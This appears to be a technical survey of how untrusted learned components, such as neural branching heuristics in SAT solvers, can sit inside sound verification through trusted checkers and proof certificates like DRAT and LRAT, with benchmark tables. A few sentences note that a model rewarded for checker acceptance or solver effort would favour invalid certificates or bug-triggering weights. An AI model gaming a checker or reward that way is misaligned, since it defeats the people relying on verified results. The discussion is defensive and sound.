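# Using Untrusted Learned Heuristics in Sound Verification: SAT and Integer Programming Solvers, Proof Search and Trusted Checkers

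## Background: soundness, certificates and untrusted search

Programs that prove things usually contain a part that guesses. A solver for logic puzzles must pick which case to try next, and a program searching for a mathematical proof must pick which lemma to use. For decades programmers wrote rules of thumb for these guesses by hand. More recently they have used learned components, such as a neural network that picks the next case or a language model that writes a whole proof. A learned component can be wrong in unforeseen ways, and nobody can yet prove much about what a large one will do. Yet people use these programs to establish that a circuit, a piece of software or a theorem is correct, where a false result may be worse than none. An unreliable component can work inside a reliable procedure without weakening the procedure's guarantee, but only under certain designs.

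The *proposer* is the untrusted component, learned or not, that suggests a choice, a candidate or a proof. A verification procedure is *sound* if everything it certifies is true. It is *complete* if it eventually certifies every true statement of the kind it handles. The two properties are independent. Namjoshi and Zuck's *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives the extreme case of a procedure that rejects everything, which is sound but useless.

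Suppose we want to show that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding the two numbers takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them and get 8,051. The pair is a *certificate*, data that lets a separate program confirm an answer without repeating the search. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects a certificate for a given statement. Here it tests that both factors are whole numbers greater than 1 and that their product is 8,051. The test is the same whether the pair came from a factoring program, a poorly trained neural network or a lucky guess.

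The multiplication routine, the compiler that translated the checker and the processor that runs it all belong to the *trusted computing base*, which is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for an accepted answer to be true. The processor is included because hardware can be faulty too. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a long survey of programs that justify their own answers, mentions a version of the Pentium chip that divided incorrectly because its lookup table was incomplete. A checker that relied on that division could have given a wrong answer even if its own code was correct.

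### Why the proposer's reliability does not matter

Write V for the checker, x for a statement and w for a certificate. V is sound if the following holds:

for every x and every w, if V accepts (x, w), then x is true.

Suppose that V is sound and accepts a pair (x, w). Then x is true regardless of where the certificate w came from, because the soundness condition does not depend on its origin. Namjoshi and Zuck state the same condition for programs in general, where the statement is that y is a correct output for input x. They also give the contrapositive, that if y is incorrect, there is no certificate the checker would accept.

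The words "every w" make this a worst-case requirement. Suppose the factoring checker does not test that both factors exceed 1. It would then accept 1 and 8,053 as evidence that 8,053 is composite, although 8,053 is prime. A thousand trial runs with an ordinary factoring program would not reveal the bug, because such a program never submits 1 as a factor. Good behaviour on typical certificates therefore gives little assurance, and even less when the proposer is a model that was rewarded for acceptance during training, since such training favours any certificate the checker accepts, valid or not.

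Casting out nines is an old schoolroom check on multiplication that McConnell and colleagues trace back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. It reduces each number to a single digit by repeatedly summing its digits, then checks that the product of the factors' digits reduces to the same digit as the proposed answer. For 83 × 97, the factors reduce to 2 and 7, whose product, 14, reduces to 5. The correct answer, 8,051, also reduces to 5, but so does 8,501, which has two digits swapped. Because the check compares only these digits, it catches most random slips, letting through about one wrong number in nine, but a proposer that can choose its wrong answer can always choose one that passes.

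Casting out nines compares remainders after division by 9. McConnell and colleagues describe a fix, which is to divide by a prime drawn at random from a large enough range. Any particular wrong product then fails the check with high probability. This guarantee is probabilistic, and it holds only if the prime is drawn after the proposer has committed to an answer.

### Two designs

There are two common ways to fit a proposer into a sound procedure, and a single problem can show both. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. It is *bipartite* if one can colour every vertex red or green so that each edge joins a red vertex to a green one. The usual algorithm for a connected graph colours one vertex red. It then repeatedly picks a coloured vertex that it has not yet processed and gives that vertex's uncoloured neighbours the opposite colour. Finally, it checks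 every edge, and if any edge joins two vertices of the same colour, the graph is not bipartite.

The algorithm can pick any unprocessed vertex and still return the right answer. This is a *choice point*, a place in an algorithm where every permitted option keeps the result correct. In the choice-point design, the proposer only selects from a list of permitted options, so even its worst selection can only slow the algorithm down.

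This design requires trusting everything except the proposer. The list must contain only safe options, the program must reject any reply that is not on the list, and the code that carries out the selected step must be correct. If the final inspection skips an edge, the program can call a graph bipartite when it is not, however good the proposer is. The proof of correctness must also cover every possible sequence of choices. A learned proposer may well produce sequences that no hand-written rule ever did, and so reach code that never ran in years of ordinary use.

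The certificate design lets the proposer output anything, and a checker tests the result. For a bipartite graph, the certificate is a two-colouring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of each edge have different colours. For a graph that is not bipartite, the certificate is a cycle with an odd number of edges. Such a cycle cannot be two-coloured, because the colours would have to alternate around it and the starting vertex would need both. The checker confirms that the edges exist, form a closed loop and are odd in number.

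The user must trust the checker and the short argument that a valid certificate makes the statement true, but not the search or the theory behind it. McConnell and colleagues stress that a user can accept an odd cycle as proof that a graph is not bipartite without knowing that every non-bipartite graph contains one. That theorem matters for completeness, because it shows that a certificate always exists. Checking certificates therefore protects against incorrect algorithms as well as faulty implementations of correct ones.

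Checkers also tend to be small. In LEDA, a widely used library of graph and geometry algorithms, the module that finds maximum matchings (the largest possible set of edges with no shared endpoint) has 280 lines of code and its checker has 26. The planarity module, which tests whether one can draw a graph in the plane without crossings, has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. Programs of that length are short enough to verify formally, and Namjoshi and Zuck used the proof assistant Ivy to verify a checker for sorting.

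Sorting also shows how a short checker can test the wrong thing. The checker must confirm both that the output is in ascending order and that it contains exactly the elements of the input. If it checked only the order, a program that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input would pass. Namjoshi and Zuck have the sorting program list where each output element stood in the input, and their checker uses this to confirm the match in time proportional to the length of the list. McConnell and colleagues add that the checker needs the original input, in a private copy or under protection, because a faulty program could otherwise overwrite the input and then give a correct answer for the new one. In the certificate design, the statement must therefore come from the user, not the proposer.

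A complete log of a program's computation is not a useful certificate. It is easy to compare with the program's code, but one can conclude from it that the answer is right only after proving the program correct. McConnell and colleagues exclude such logs for that reason. The choice-point design can do without a certificate because it rests on this harder proof, which covers the whole program and is done in advance. A solver can combine the two designs by taking a learned component's advice at its choice points and also writing out a certificate. A bug in the solver then leads to a rejected certificate instead of a false result.

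### Speed and completeness

Neither design guarantees a quick answer, or any answer. When the proposer makes selections at choice points, bad ones can turn a search of seconds into one of years. The search may also run forever, unless the designer has proved that it ends for every sequence of choices. When the proposer supplies certificates, it may keep submitting invalid ones indefinitely.

A rejected certificate also leaves the statement undecided. The answer may be wrong, or it may be right and only the certificate defective, but the user has to discard the answer either way. For example, rejecting the pair 83 and 96 as a factorization of 8,051 does not show that 8,051 is prime.

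For some kinds of statement, no proposer can succeed every time, however well trained. Namjoshi and Zuck give the example of the claim that a given program halts. A step count can serve as the certificate, because the checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program halts, so no algorithm can reliably supply the step count or report that none exists. A heuristic that finds the count for many programs is still useful, because anyone can confirm its answers. The quality of a learned proposer determines how many true statements the procedure certifies and how long that takes.

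### Certificates for "yes" and for "no"

The length of a certificate can depend on which answer it supports. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A satisfying assignment certifies a "yes", and the checker verifies it by substituting the values and evaluating the formula once. No single assignment can certify a "no", because all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables must fail, and for 100 variables a list of the failures would have more than 10³⁰ entries. McConnell and colleagues describe a naive solver that tries random assignments until one works. It certifies every "yes" it finds but runs forever on an unsatisfiable formula.

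A proof can be far shorter than the list. Consider a formula that requires all four of these conditions:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

The first pair forces a to be true, whatever b is, and the last pair forces a to be false, so the conditions contradict each other. This argument shows the contradiction without going through the assignments one by one. It is a small *resolution proof*, a chain of steps that each merge two conditions into a new one. Each step is easy to check, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

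A cleverer proof system might give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems with certificates for their "yes" answers that a program can check efficiently. Both the certificate's length and the checking time must be bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. The class coNP is the counterpart for "no" answers. Namjoshi and Zuck note that if every unsatisfiable formula had a proof of polynomial length, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most specialists doubt that they are, but nobody has proved that they differ. Such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described that problem as unsolved on 28 November 2026.

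These limits concern the worst formulas of each size and do not prevent anyone from certifying a particular hard case. In their survey, McConnell and his co-authors reject a suggestion from some colleagues to reserve the term "certifying" for algorithms whose certificates are always short. One of their examples is the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities. A heuristic found the tour, and Applegate and colleagues then certified that no shorter one exists, although finding shortest tours is NP-hard.

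### Origins

The idea of checking formal proofs is older than the computer. De Bruijn, in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, credits Leibniz and Boole with the idea of replacing reasoning with a kind of algebra, which they lacked the means to develop far.

Robin Milner built a proof-checking program called LCF at Stanford in 1972 and began a successor at Edinburgh around 1973, partly because large proofs could exhaust the Stanford computer's memory. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) puts that memory at about one megabyte. Milner chose to discard proofs and keep just the theorems, and the programming language ensured that only the rules of inference could produce a theorem. Users could then write their own search procedures, and Milner pointed out that even an invalid one could not yield a false theorem. LCF is in effect a choice-point design, in which every option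 is a sound logical step.

The de Bruijn criterion, named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, is the opposite policy. As Paulson (2022) describes it in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, a system stores the full low-level proof as a certificate that an independent program can check later.

Outside logic, *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) started a theory of checking ordinary computations. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) reproduces Blum's definition, which requires the checker to work for every program that halts on all inputs, again a worst-case requirement. If the program's answer on the given input is wrong, the checker must report a bug with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, where the user picks k. Such a checker needs no certificate, because it can run the program on other inputs. For example, to check a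 claimed value of aᵇ, it can pick a random f, use the program to compute aᶠ and aᵇ⁺ᶠ, and test whether the claimed value times aᶠ equals aᵇ⁺ᶠ. Kompella and Adleman's full method also tests that the program is right on most exponents, because consistent errors could otherwise go undetected.

Proof-carrying code brought certificates into computer security. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee had an operating system publish a safety policy and accept a program from an unknown source only if it came with a formal proof of compliance. The later system in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* reduced the code that must be trusted to under 2,700 lines, including the checker, the logic and the definition of safety.

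The term "certifying algorithm" dates from 2006, but the research behind it grew out of a bug in LEDA. In 1993 a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher a graph that LEDA's planarity test had declared impossible to draw without crossings, together with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was correct and well known, but its implementation contained a mistake that took them some days to find. The program already supplied an embedding with each "yes", but it gave no evidence for a "no", and the error was in a "no" answer. By 1994 they had a version that also backed each "no" with a certificate, a part of the graph that matches one of two patterns known to be impossible to draw without crossings. This version took quadratic instead of linear time until they found a better method. Software verification has since adopted the same idea. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer,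 2025) presents it as the model for "verification witnesses", files in which one verification tool records the grounds for its verdict so that another can check them.

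## Learned choices inside SAT solvers

A SAT solver reads a formula as a list of *clauses*. A clause is a set of *literals*, at least one of which must be true, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Most modern solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), a search method that guesses values for variables and derives new clauses from any contradictions that result. The solver is free to choose each guess, so a neural network can make the guesses without affecting the correctness of the answer.

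### How CDCL works

The solver keeps a *trail*, an ordered list of the values it has given to variables so far, and repeats five steps:

1. Decide: pick a variable that has no value yet and guess true or false.
2. Propagate: find a clause in which every literal but one is false and the last has no value. That last literal must be true, so add it to the trail with a note of the clause that forced it. Continue until nothing more follows.
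3. Analyse the conflict: if propagation makes every literal of some clause false, use the notes to trace which earlier values caused this.
4. Learn a clause: add a new clause that rules out that combination of values.
5. Jump back: undo guesses as far as the earliest point at which the new clause would have forced a value, set that value and propagate again. This can undo many guesses at once.

The solver reports "satisfiable" when every variable has a value and no clause is false. It reports "unsatisfiable" when a conflict arises and the trail contains no guesses.

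The learned clause follows from the formula whichever variables the solver guessed, because conflict analysis is a chain of resolution steps. Resolution merges "C or x" and "D or not x" into "C or D", which follows because x is either true or false. The solver starts with the clause that became false and merges it with the clause that forced the most recently assigned of its literals. It repeats this until only one literal in the result was assigned since the latest guess. Each clause it brings into the chain is either part of the original formula or was learned earlier. The guesses determine which clauses the solver merges but are never used as premises, so the learned clause holds in every satisfying assignment, including those that disagree with all the guesses.

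The effect of a bad heuristic is visible in the four clauses from the previous section: (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b) and (not a or not b). Suppose the problem also has ten variables that occur in no clause, and the heuristic branches on these first. After these ten guesses, the solver guesses that a is false. The clause (a or b) then forces b to be true, which makes (a or not b) false. The solver merges these two clauses, which removes b and leaves the one-literal clause a. It learns this clause, discards all eleven guesses and sets a to true. Now (not a or b) forces b to be true, which makes (not a or not b) false. No guesses remain to undo after this second conflict, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable".

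Plain backtracking learns no clauses and undoes only the latest guess. After refuting both values of a, it flips the tenth irrelevant variable and refutes both values of a again. It does this for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings of the irrelevant variables, with two conflicts each time, before it gives the same answer.

### Why the guesses cannot make the answer wrong

The standard proof of these properties comes from Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*. They describe a solver by rules that fix which steps it may take in a given state, and they leave open how it chooses among them. A state consists of the trail and the current set of clauses. (Their rule for guessing admits only variables that occur in some clause, so it would exclude the ten in the example. Ten variables confined to clauses unrelated to a and b would cause the same repetition.)

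In every state that the rules can reach, the current clauses are logically equivalent to the original formula, and every value on the trail that is not a guess follows from the formula and the guesses before it. If a clause is false and the trail contains no guesses, the formula implies both the clause and its negation, so it is unsatisfiable. If every variable has a value and no clause is false, the trail is a satisfying assignment.

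The termination proof compares trails level by level, where each guess opens a new level. The trail with more values before the first guess is more advanced. If two trails tie there, the proof compares the number of values between the first and second guesses, and so on. Propagating and jumping back both add a value to some level and leave earlier levels intact, while a new guess extends the trail. Every step therefore advances the trail, and a finite set of variables allows only finitely many advances. The argument does not depend on the quality of the guesses, so it holds whether a neural network or a hand-written rule makes them.

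### Where a model can intervene

In the deciding step, the solver chooses a variable and its *polarity*, meaning which value to try first. A model can control both choices completely as long as the variable it picks has no value yet, which the solver can check with one lookup. If the model supplies scores instead of picking a variable, the solver should reject any score that is not a valid number, because comparing it with other scores can disorder the queue of variables.

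The solver must also put the model's suggestion on the trail as a guess that it can undo. Suppose the formula is (a or b) and (a or not b), which is satisfied when a is true, and a model suggests setting a to false. If the solver treats this as a guess, it reaches a conflict, learns the clause a, and then finds a satisfying assignment. If the program instead added "not a" to the formula as a clause, the solver would wrongly report "unsatisfiable". Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) therefore specify in *SAT-ACT* that each literal they force on the solver is an ordinary decision that it can reverse.

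A restart clears the trail and keeps the clauses. This is always sound, but a model that restarted the solver after every guess would keep it running forever. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues prove that the search ends if each interval between restarts contains more search steps than the one before. Only finitely many trails exist and none recurs within an interval, so an interval eventually becomes long enough for the search to finish. A solver can therefore let a model choose when to restart, as long as the solver enforces a minimum interval and keeps raising it.

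Solvers also delete learned clauses to save memory and time. Deletion is sound if the remaining clauses still imply the deleted one. Learned clauses always meet this condition as long as the original clauses stay. Original clauses usually do not, and deleting one may let the solver accept an assignment that violates the user's formula. The solver must also keep any clause it still needs to explain a value on the trail. The search ends as long as the solver follows the rule about restarts and does not endlessly learn and delete clauses without taking a search step in between. However, deleting clauses can slow the search severely. Without learned clauses, a refutation amounts to a tree-shaped resolution proof, and for some families of formulas every such proof is exponentially longer than the shortest general resolution proof.

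Clauses suggested by a model are riskier, because adding one is sound only if the formula implies it. Testing this is in general as hard as SAT itself, since it means showing that the formula has no solution in which all the clause's literals are false. A quick test is enough in some cases. The solver sets all those literals to false and propagates, and if this leads to a conflict, the formula implies the clause. If it doesn't, the solver should discard the clause or use it only as advice on what to guess next. To ensure termination, the solver must also limit how many clauses it adds between search steps.

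Preprocessing rewrites the formula before the search. One classic step sets a literal to true when it occurs in the formula but its negation does not. This can discard some satisfying assignments but never all of them. A model may choose which steps to apply, and in what order, from a fixed list of transformations known to preserve satisfiability. The program must also limit the number of steps, in case two of them undo each other, and convert any solution back into one for the original formula. If a model rewrites the formula freely, the solver works on the model's formula instead of the user's. A model that writes the solver's code falls outside the choice-point design.

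### Early learned heuristics

The main obstacle to learned guessing is speed. A solver assigns tens of thousands of values per second, but one query to a neural network about an industrial formula can take hundreds or even thousands of milliseconds. Selsam and Bjørner (2019) report these figures in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, and they therefore queried their network, NeuroCore, only occasionally.

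Selsam and Bjørner trained NeuroCore to predict which variables occur in an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the clauses that is contradictory on its own. The solvers they modified normally branch on the variable with the highest activity score. After t conflicts, this score is the sum of ρᵗ⁻ⁱ over every conflict i in which the variable took part, where ρ is a constant below 1, so recent conflicts count most. In MiniSat, they overwrote all the scores with the network's predictions every 100 seconds. The predictions' effect on the scores faded within a fraction of a second, but by then the predictions had moved the search to another part of the formula.

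The modified MiniSat solved 205 of the 400 problems from the 2018 SAT Competition within 5,000 seconds each, against 187 for the original. Sixteen of the 18 additional problems were satisfiable. In a control experiment, another solver, Glucose, solved just as many competition problems with random numbers as with the network's scores, so what the network learned may not explain such gains. The benefit there probably came from occasionally disturbing the search. The network's scores did help on 303 scheduling problems, whose easier subproblems had been part of the training data. Glucose solved 20% more of these problems with the scores and 2.5% fewer with random numbers.

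*NeuroBack* (2021) runs its network only once, before solving starts, to predict the values that variables take in most or all satisfying assignments. The solver Kissat uses these values as its initial polarities. One query per formula takes little enough computation to run without a graphics processor.

### Recent results

Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, also query their network once per formula, but their method, RLAF, trains it on the solver's actual effort. For each variable x, the network outputs a polarity and a positive weight w(x). The solver multiplies each variable's usual score by w(x) and branches on the variable with the largest result, so its own heuristic stays active throughout. Each training round draws 40 sets of weights and polarities for each of 100 formulas and runs the solver on all 4,000 combinations. It then updates the network to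 make it more likely to produce the sets that needed fewer decisions than the average for the same formula.

This reward measures only the solver's computational effort, so if a bug ended some searches early with a wrong answer, training would favour weights that triggered the bug. The proof that every sequence of guesses is safe therefore matters more here than for a hand-designed heuristic.

Tönshoff and Grohe trained their network on formulas that take a fraction of a second to solve and tested it on much harder ones. The table gives mean solving times in seconds, including the network's running time, for Glucose and for March, a solver that examines the consequences of candidate guesses before choosing one.

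| Problems | Glucose | Glucose with RLAF | March | March with RLAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 400 variables, satisfiable | 598.35 | 186.70 | 7.27 | 5.51 |
| Random, 400 variables, unsatisfiable | 1,895.62 | 1,112.71 | 27.49 | 27.51 |
| Colouring graphs of 600 vertices, unsatisfiable | 193.96 | 155.23 | 313.57 | 197.12 |
| Breaking a cipher, hardest setting, unsatisfiable | 162.45 | 64.95 | 467.38 | 169.22 |

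The gains are large in most rows. March gained nothing on unsatisfiable random formulas, because it needed only about 1% fewer decisions and the time spent running the network cancelled the saving. The choice of solver also matters far more than the learned guidance on those formulas, since March without a network is about 40 times as fast as Glucose with one.

Industrial formulas are harder to speed up. Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, trained a network to rank the variables before the search. They first measured how much the choice of first variable matters by putting each of 50 variables first 1,000 times. On four industrial formulas, starting with the best variable was between 0.8% and 22.5% faster than starting with the median one. They then trained the network on random formulas with 20 to 40 variables. The predicted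 order reduced the number of propagations on formulas with up to 200 variables, in some cases by more than half, but the benefit shrank quickly as formulas grew. They found no significant speed-up on the main track of the 2024 SAT Competition.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest two causes: a good order is harder to predict for large formulas, and in a long search the solver's own scores soon overwrite the initial ones. To counter the overwriting, they added the predicted order back to the scores at every restart. This made MiniSat slower on larger formulas, perhaps because it kept erasing the solver's information about recent conflicts.

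SAT-ACT queries its network during the search, up to three or five times per run. To collect training data, Sun and colleagues stop the solver CaDiCaL at selected points and try setting each of up to eight variables to true and to false. They run the solver separately for each of these guesses, up to 16 in all, starting from the same state. One guess ranks above another if, for example, only its run finishes within a limit, or if its run needs fewer conflicts, propagations, decisions or restarts and no more of any of the others. If the measures disagree, the pair stays unranked. The network learns to reproduce the ranking, so the solver does not need the trial runs later.

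Sun and colleagues also built five earlier methods into the same version of CaDiCaL, which removes the differences between solvers that make published numbers hard to compare. Besides NeuroCore and RLAF, these were Graph-Q-SAT, which learns to branch by reinforcement learning; SATformer, which predicts cores with a different kind of network from NeuroCore's; and ImitSAT, which imitates decisions recorded from a solver. The test formulas had 40 to 200 variables and came from three generators, SR, CA and PS. The table shows the change in total conflicts relative to CaDiCaL without a network.

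| Method | Network calls per run | SR | CA | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCore | up to 5 | −38.4% | −6.1% | −22.3% |
| Graph-Q-SAT | up to 5 | −24.4% | −6.7% | −3.9% |
| SATformer | 1 | −12.2% | −10.6% | −15.4% |
| ImitSAT | up to 5 | −0.4% | +1.5% | −1.8% |
| RLAF | 1 | −27.0% | −23.4% | −20.1% |
| SAT-ACT | up to 5 | −42.5% | −20.9% | −43.7% |

These savings are in search effort rather than time, since CaDiCaL often solves such small formulas in milliseconds, while five calls to SAT-ACT's network take 69 to 101 milliseconds on average. The savings are also smaller on larger formulas, as Eriksson and colleagues found for their method. On formulas from the same generators with 200 to 400 variables, SAT-ACT used up to three network calls and reduced conflicts by 28% on SR but by less than 4% on CA and PS.

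For the SAT Competition problems of 2023 to 2025, Sun and colleagues trained a separate network on problems from earlier years. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, CaDiCaL solved 768 of the 1,200 problems without the network and 773 with it. Both versions solved 752 of them, and on these the guided version took 10% less time in total, including the wait for the network. It was faster on 448 and slower on 304. The gain on industrial problems is therefore small. Part of it may again come from the interruption itself, since this comparison did not include a run with random scores.

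The two versions agreed on whether each of the 752 problems was satisfiable, as the theory predicts. This agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right, because both versions run the same CaDiCaL code and a bug there could cause the same wrong answer in both. Stronger evidence would come from a proof that the solver writes out for a separate checker.

Other researchers are still working on predicting unsatisfiable cores. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs*, use the fact that negating every literal in a formula doesn't change which clauses form an unsatisfiable core. They train their network to give consistent predictions for both versions of the formula. They also mention learned models for restarts and clause deletion, so researchers have tried learning at most of the places where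 a model can guide a solver.

### Networks that answer on their own

A stand-alone neural solver predicts whether a formula is satisfiable without using a search procedure. A satisfying assignment would serve as a certificate, but a prediction of "unsatisfiable" alone gives a checker nothing to verify. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), a network trained on formulas with small unsatisfiable cores learned to detect the cores and predict "unsat" with high confidence. In 98% of the test cases, the literals of the core formed a separate cluster in the network's internal activations. Such a cluster can help another program construct a resolution proof, but the cluster and the network's confidence don't prove that the formula is unsatisfiable.

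More training cannot remove this limitation entirely. Most of these methods use graph neural networks, which pass messages between the nodes of a graph that represents the formula, and which cannot distinguish certain different graphs. In *MILP-SAT-GNN*, Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025) prove that standard graph neural networks cannot always tell satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas in a class they call foldable. If each node starts with a random number, a network can approximate the correct answers on any finite dataset as closely as desired. Cardillo and colleagues call this approximately sound and complete, but it is much weaker than soundness because it covers only a fixed collection of formulas and gives no guarantee for new ones.

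Tönshoff and Grohe acknowledge that the network in RLAF has the same limitation on highly symmetric formulas. In RLAF, this only gives the solver poorer weights, which may slow it down.

One can use a stand-alone prediction in a sound procedure by leaving the proof to a solver. Selsam and Bjørner tried this on artificial graph-colouring problems with tiny cores. They gave the solver Z3 only the clauses that their network rated most likely to be in the core, and doubled the number of clauses until they included the core. If a subset of the clauses is contradictory, so is the whole formula, but a satisfiable subset doesn't show that the whole formula is satisfiable. A wrong prediction therefore only means another attempt. The speed-ups were almost arbitrarily large, though real problems rarely have such small cores.

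### Limiting the lost time

Capping the number of network calls, as SAT-ACT does, limits the time spent on the network but not the damage its advice does to the search. For example, CaDiCaL solved sixteen of the competition problems within the time limit without SAT-ACT but not with it.

A simple schedule limits how much bad guidance can slow the solver down. The default solver and the guided solver run as separate processes and take alternating turns of equal length. If the faster solver needs time T on its own, then by the time it has run for T, the other has run for at most T plus one turn. The combination therefore finishes within 2T plus one turn, apart from the small amount of time spent switching. The user does not need to know in advance which solver is faster.

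In the SAT-ACT experiment, at least one of the two versions solved each of 789 problems within 5,000 seconds. Alternating between the versions would solve each of these problems within about 10,000 seconds. If the limit stayed at 5,000 seconds, alternation would be certain to solve only the problems that one version finishes in about 2,500 seconds. Running both versions at the same time on two processors avoids the delay but uses up to twice the computing power.

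The factor-of-two bound requires each solver to have its own trail, scores and clauses. A single solver that switches between two heuristics does not meet this requirement, because each phase changes the state in which the other continues. The two solvers can soundly exchange learned clauses, since each one follows from the formula. But an exchanged clause can slow a search down as well as speed it up, so the bound is no longer guaranteed.

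Theorists study this kind of trade-off as *algorithms with predictions*. *Consistency* measures how well such an algorithm performs when the prediction is good, and *robustness* measures how badly it can perform when the prediction is arbitrarily wrong. Suppose the guided solver, which would take time G alone, gets a share λ of the running time, and the default solver, which would take time D alone, gets the rest. The combination then takes at most about the smaller of G/λ and D/(1 − λ). With equal shares, that is twice the time of the faster solver. If the guided solver gets nine tenths, the combination takes about 11% longer than the guided solver alone when the advice is good, but can take ten times as long as the default solver alone when the advice is useless.

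Other results in this field build the prediction into the algorithm itself. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Boolean Satisfiability* (Attias, Gao and Reyzin, 2025) considers advice that reveals the values of a random fraction ε of the variables in an optimal assignment. This advice speeds up the algorithms with the best known worst-case running times for formulas with a fixed number of literals per clause. For the related problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, it raises an algorithm's guarantee from a fraction α of the optimum to α + (1 − α)ε. For example, with α = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee rises to 0.82. The speed-up applies to finding solutions rather than refuting formulas, because an unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying assignment from which to draw advice.

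The factor-of-two schedule works whether the formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable, but it bounds only the running time. The combined solver reports whichever answer arrives first, so a bug in either solver can make its answer wrong.

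## Checking a SAT solver's answer: proofs of unsatisfiability

CDCL's rules are proven to reach the right answer under any sequence of guesses, but a real solver has tens of thousands of lines of code that are supposed to follow those rules. One mistake in how it propagates values or stores clauses can produce a wrong "unsatisfiable", and such an error is hard to notice. The organisers of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a contest for solvers of linear constraints over true-or-false variables, check every claimed solution by substituting it into the constraints. For an "unsatisfiable" answer, they can only check whether another solver found a solution, and they warn on their results page, *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), that such an answer is not reliable.

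A solver can supply better evidence by appending each clause it learns to a file. When it reaches a conflict with no guesses left to undo, it appends the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. A separate checker reads the user's formula and this file, called a certificate, and confirms that each added clause in turn is justified. If the checker accepts every clause up to and including the empty one, the formula is unsatisfiable, regardless of which program wrote the file. The trusted computing base then includes the much smaller checker instead of the solver, its heuristics and any neural network that guides it.

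### Reverse unit propagation

The log lists clauses without their derivations, so the checker must test each one itself. In *reverse unit propagation* (RUP), the checker sets every literal of the new clause to false and then propagates as a CDCL solver does. If some clause becomes false, the new clause follows from the earlier ones and the checker adds it to its set. The previous section applied the same quick test to clauses suggested by a model.

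To see why the test is sound, suppose an assignment satisfied all the earlier clauses but not the new one. It would make every literal of the new clause false, so it would also contain every value that propagation adds. It would therefore violate the earlier clause that propagation made false, which contradicts the assumption that it satisfies them all.

For the four-clause formula from the previous sections, the log needs only two lines, the clause a and the empty clause. The checker numbers the original clauses:

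1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

To test the clause a, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so the checker accepts a as clause 5. The checker then tests the empty clause, which has no literals to set to false, so it starts by propagating. Clause 5 forces a to be true, clause 3 then forces b to be true, and this makes clause 4 false. The checker therefore accepts the empty clause, which proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. The ten irrelevant variables of the earlier example do not appear in this proof, even if the solver guessed all of them first.

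The test also catches a bug described earlier, in which a program adds a model's suggestion, "not a", as a clause to the satisfiable formula (a or b) and (a or not b). To test "not a", the checker sets a to true. This satisfies both clauses, so nothing propagates and the checker rejects the proof.

The RUP check can reject a clause that follows from the formula. If the log for the four-clause formula contained only the empty clause, the checker would have no one-literal clause to start propagating from, so it would reject the log even though the formula is unsatisfiable. Clauses that a CDCL solver learns pass the check because the solver found each one by propagation, which the checker can repeat.

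### DRAT and LRAT

The usual format for such logs is DRAT, which Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021) call the de facto standard in *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication*. A DRAT file can also record which clauses the solver has deleted, so that the checker does not waste time on them. Deleting clauses cannot make a satisfiable formula appear unsatisfiable, because removing a constraint never removes a solution.

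DRAT also admits some clauses that do not follow from the formula but leave it satisfiable if it was satisfiable before. Under the *resolution asymmetric tautology* (RAT) rule, a proof may add a clause C if C contains a literal p such that, for every current clause D containing "not p", the clause made of C and the rest of D passes the RUP test. Suppose an assignment satisfies the current clauses but not C. Changing p to true satisfies C and can only falsify clauses that contain "not p". The RUP tests guarantee that each of these clauses has another true literal, so the changed assignment satisfies everything. Solvers need this rule for preprocessing steps such as setting a literal to true when its negation never occurs. The RAT condition then holds because there is no clause D to test.

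Checking DRAT is slow because the checker has to search for the clauses that propagate. An LRAT proof lists these clauses as hints in each step. In LRAT, the proof above has one step that adds a with the hint "1, 2" and another that adds the empty clause with the hint "5, 3, 4". The checker goes through the listed clauses in order and confirms that each one forces a value, except the last, which must be false.

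*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) divides the work between two programs. The elaborator, a fast ordinary program, reads the solver's proof and adds the hints. A certified checker then tests the result against the original formula. Nobody has to trust the elaborator, and it does no harm if it turns a faulty proof into a correct one, since the final proof is still valid. Baek and colleagues designed FRAT, an intermediate format that lets the solver supply some of the hints and so reduces elaboration time.

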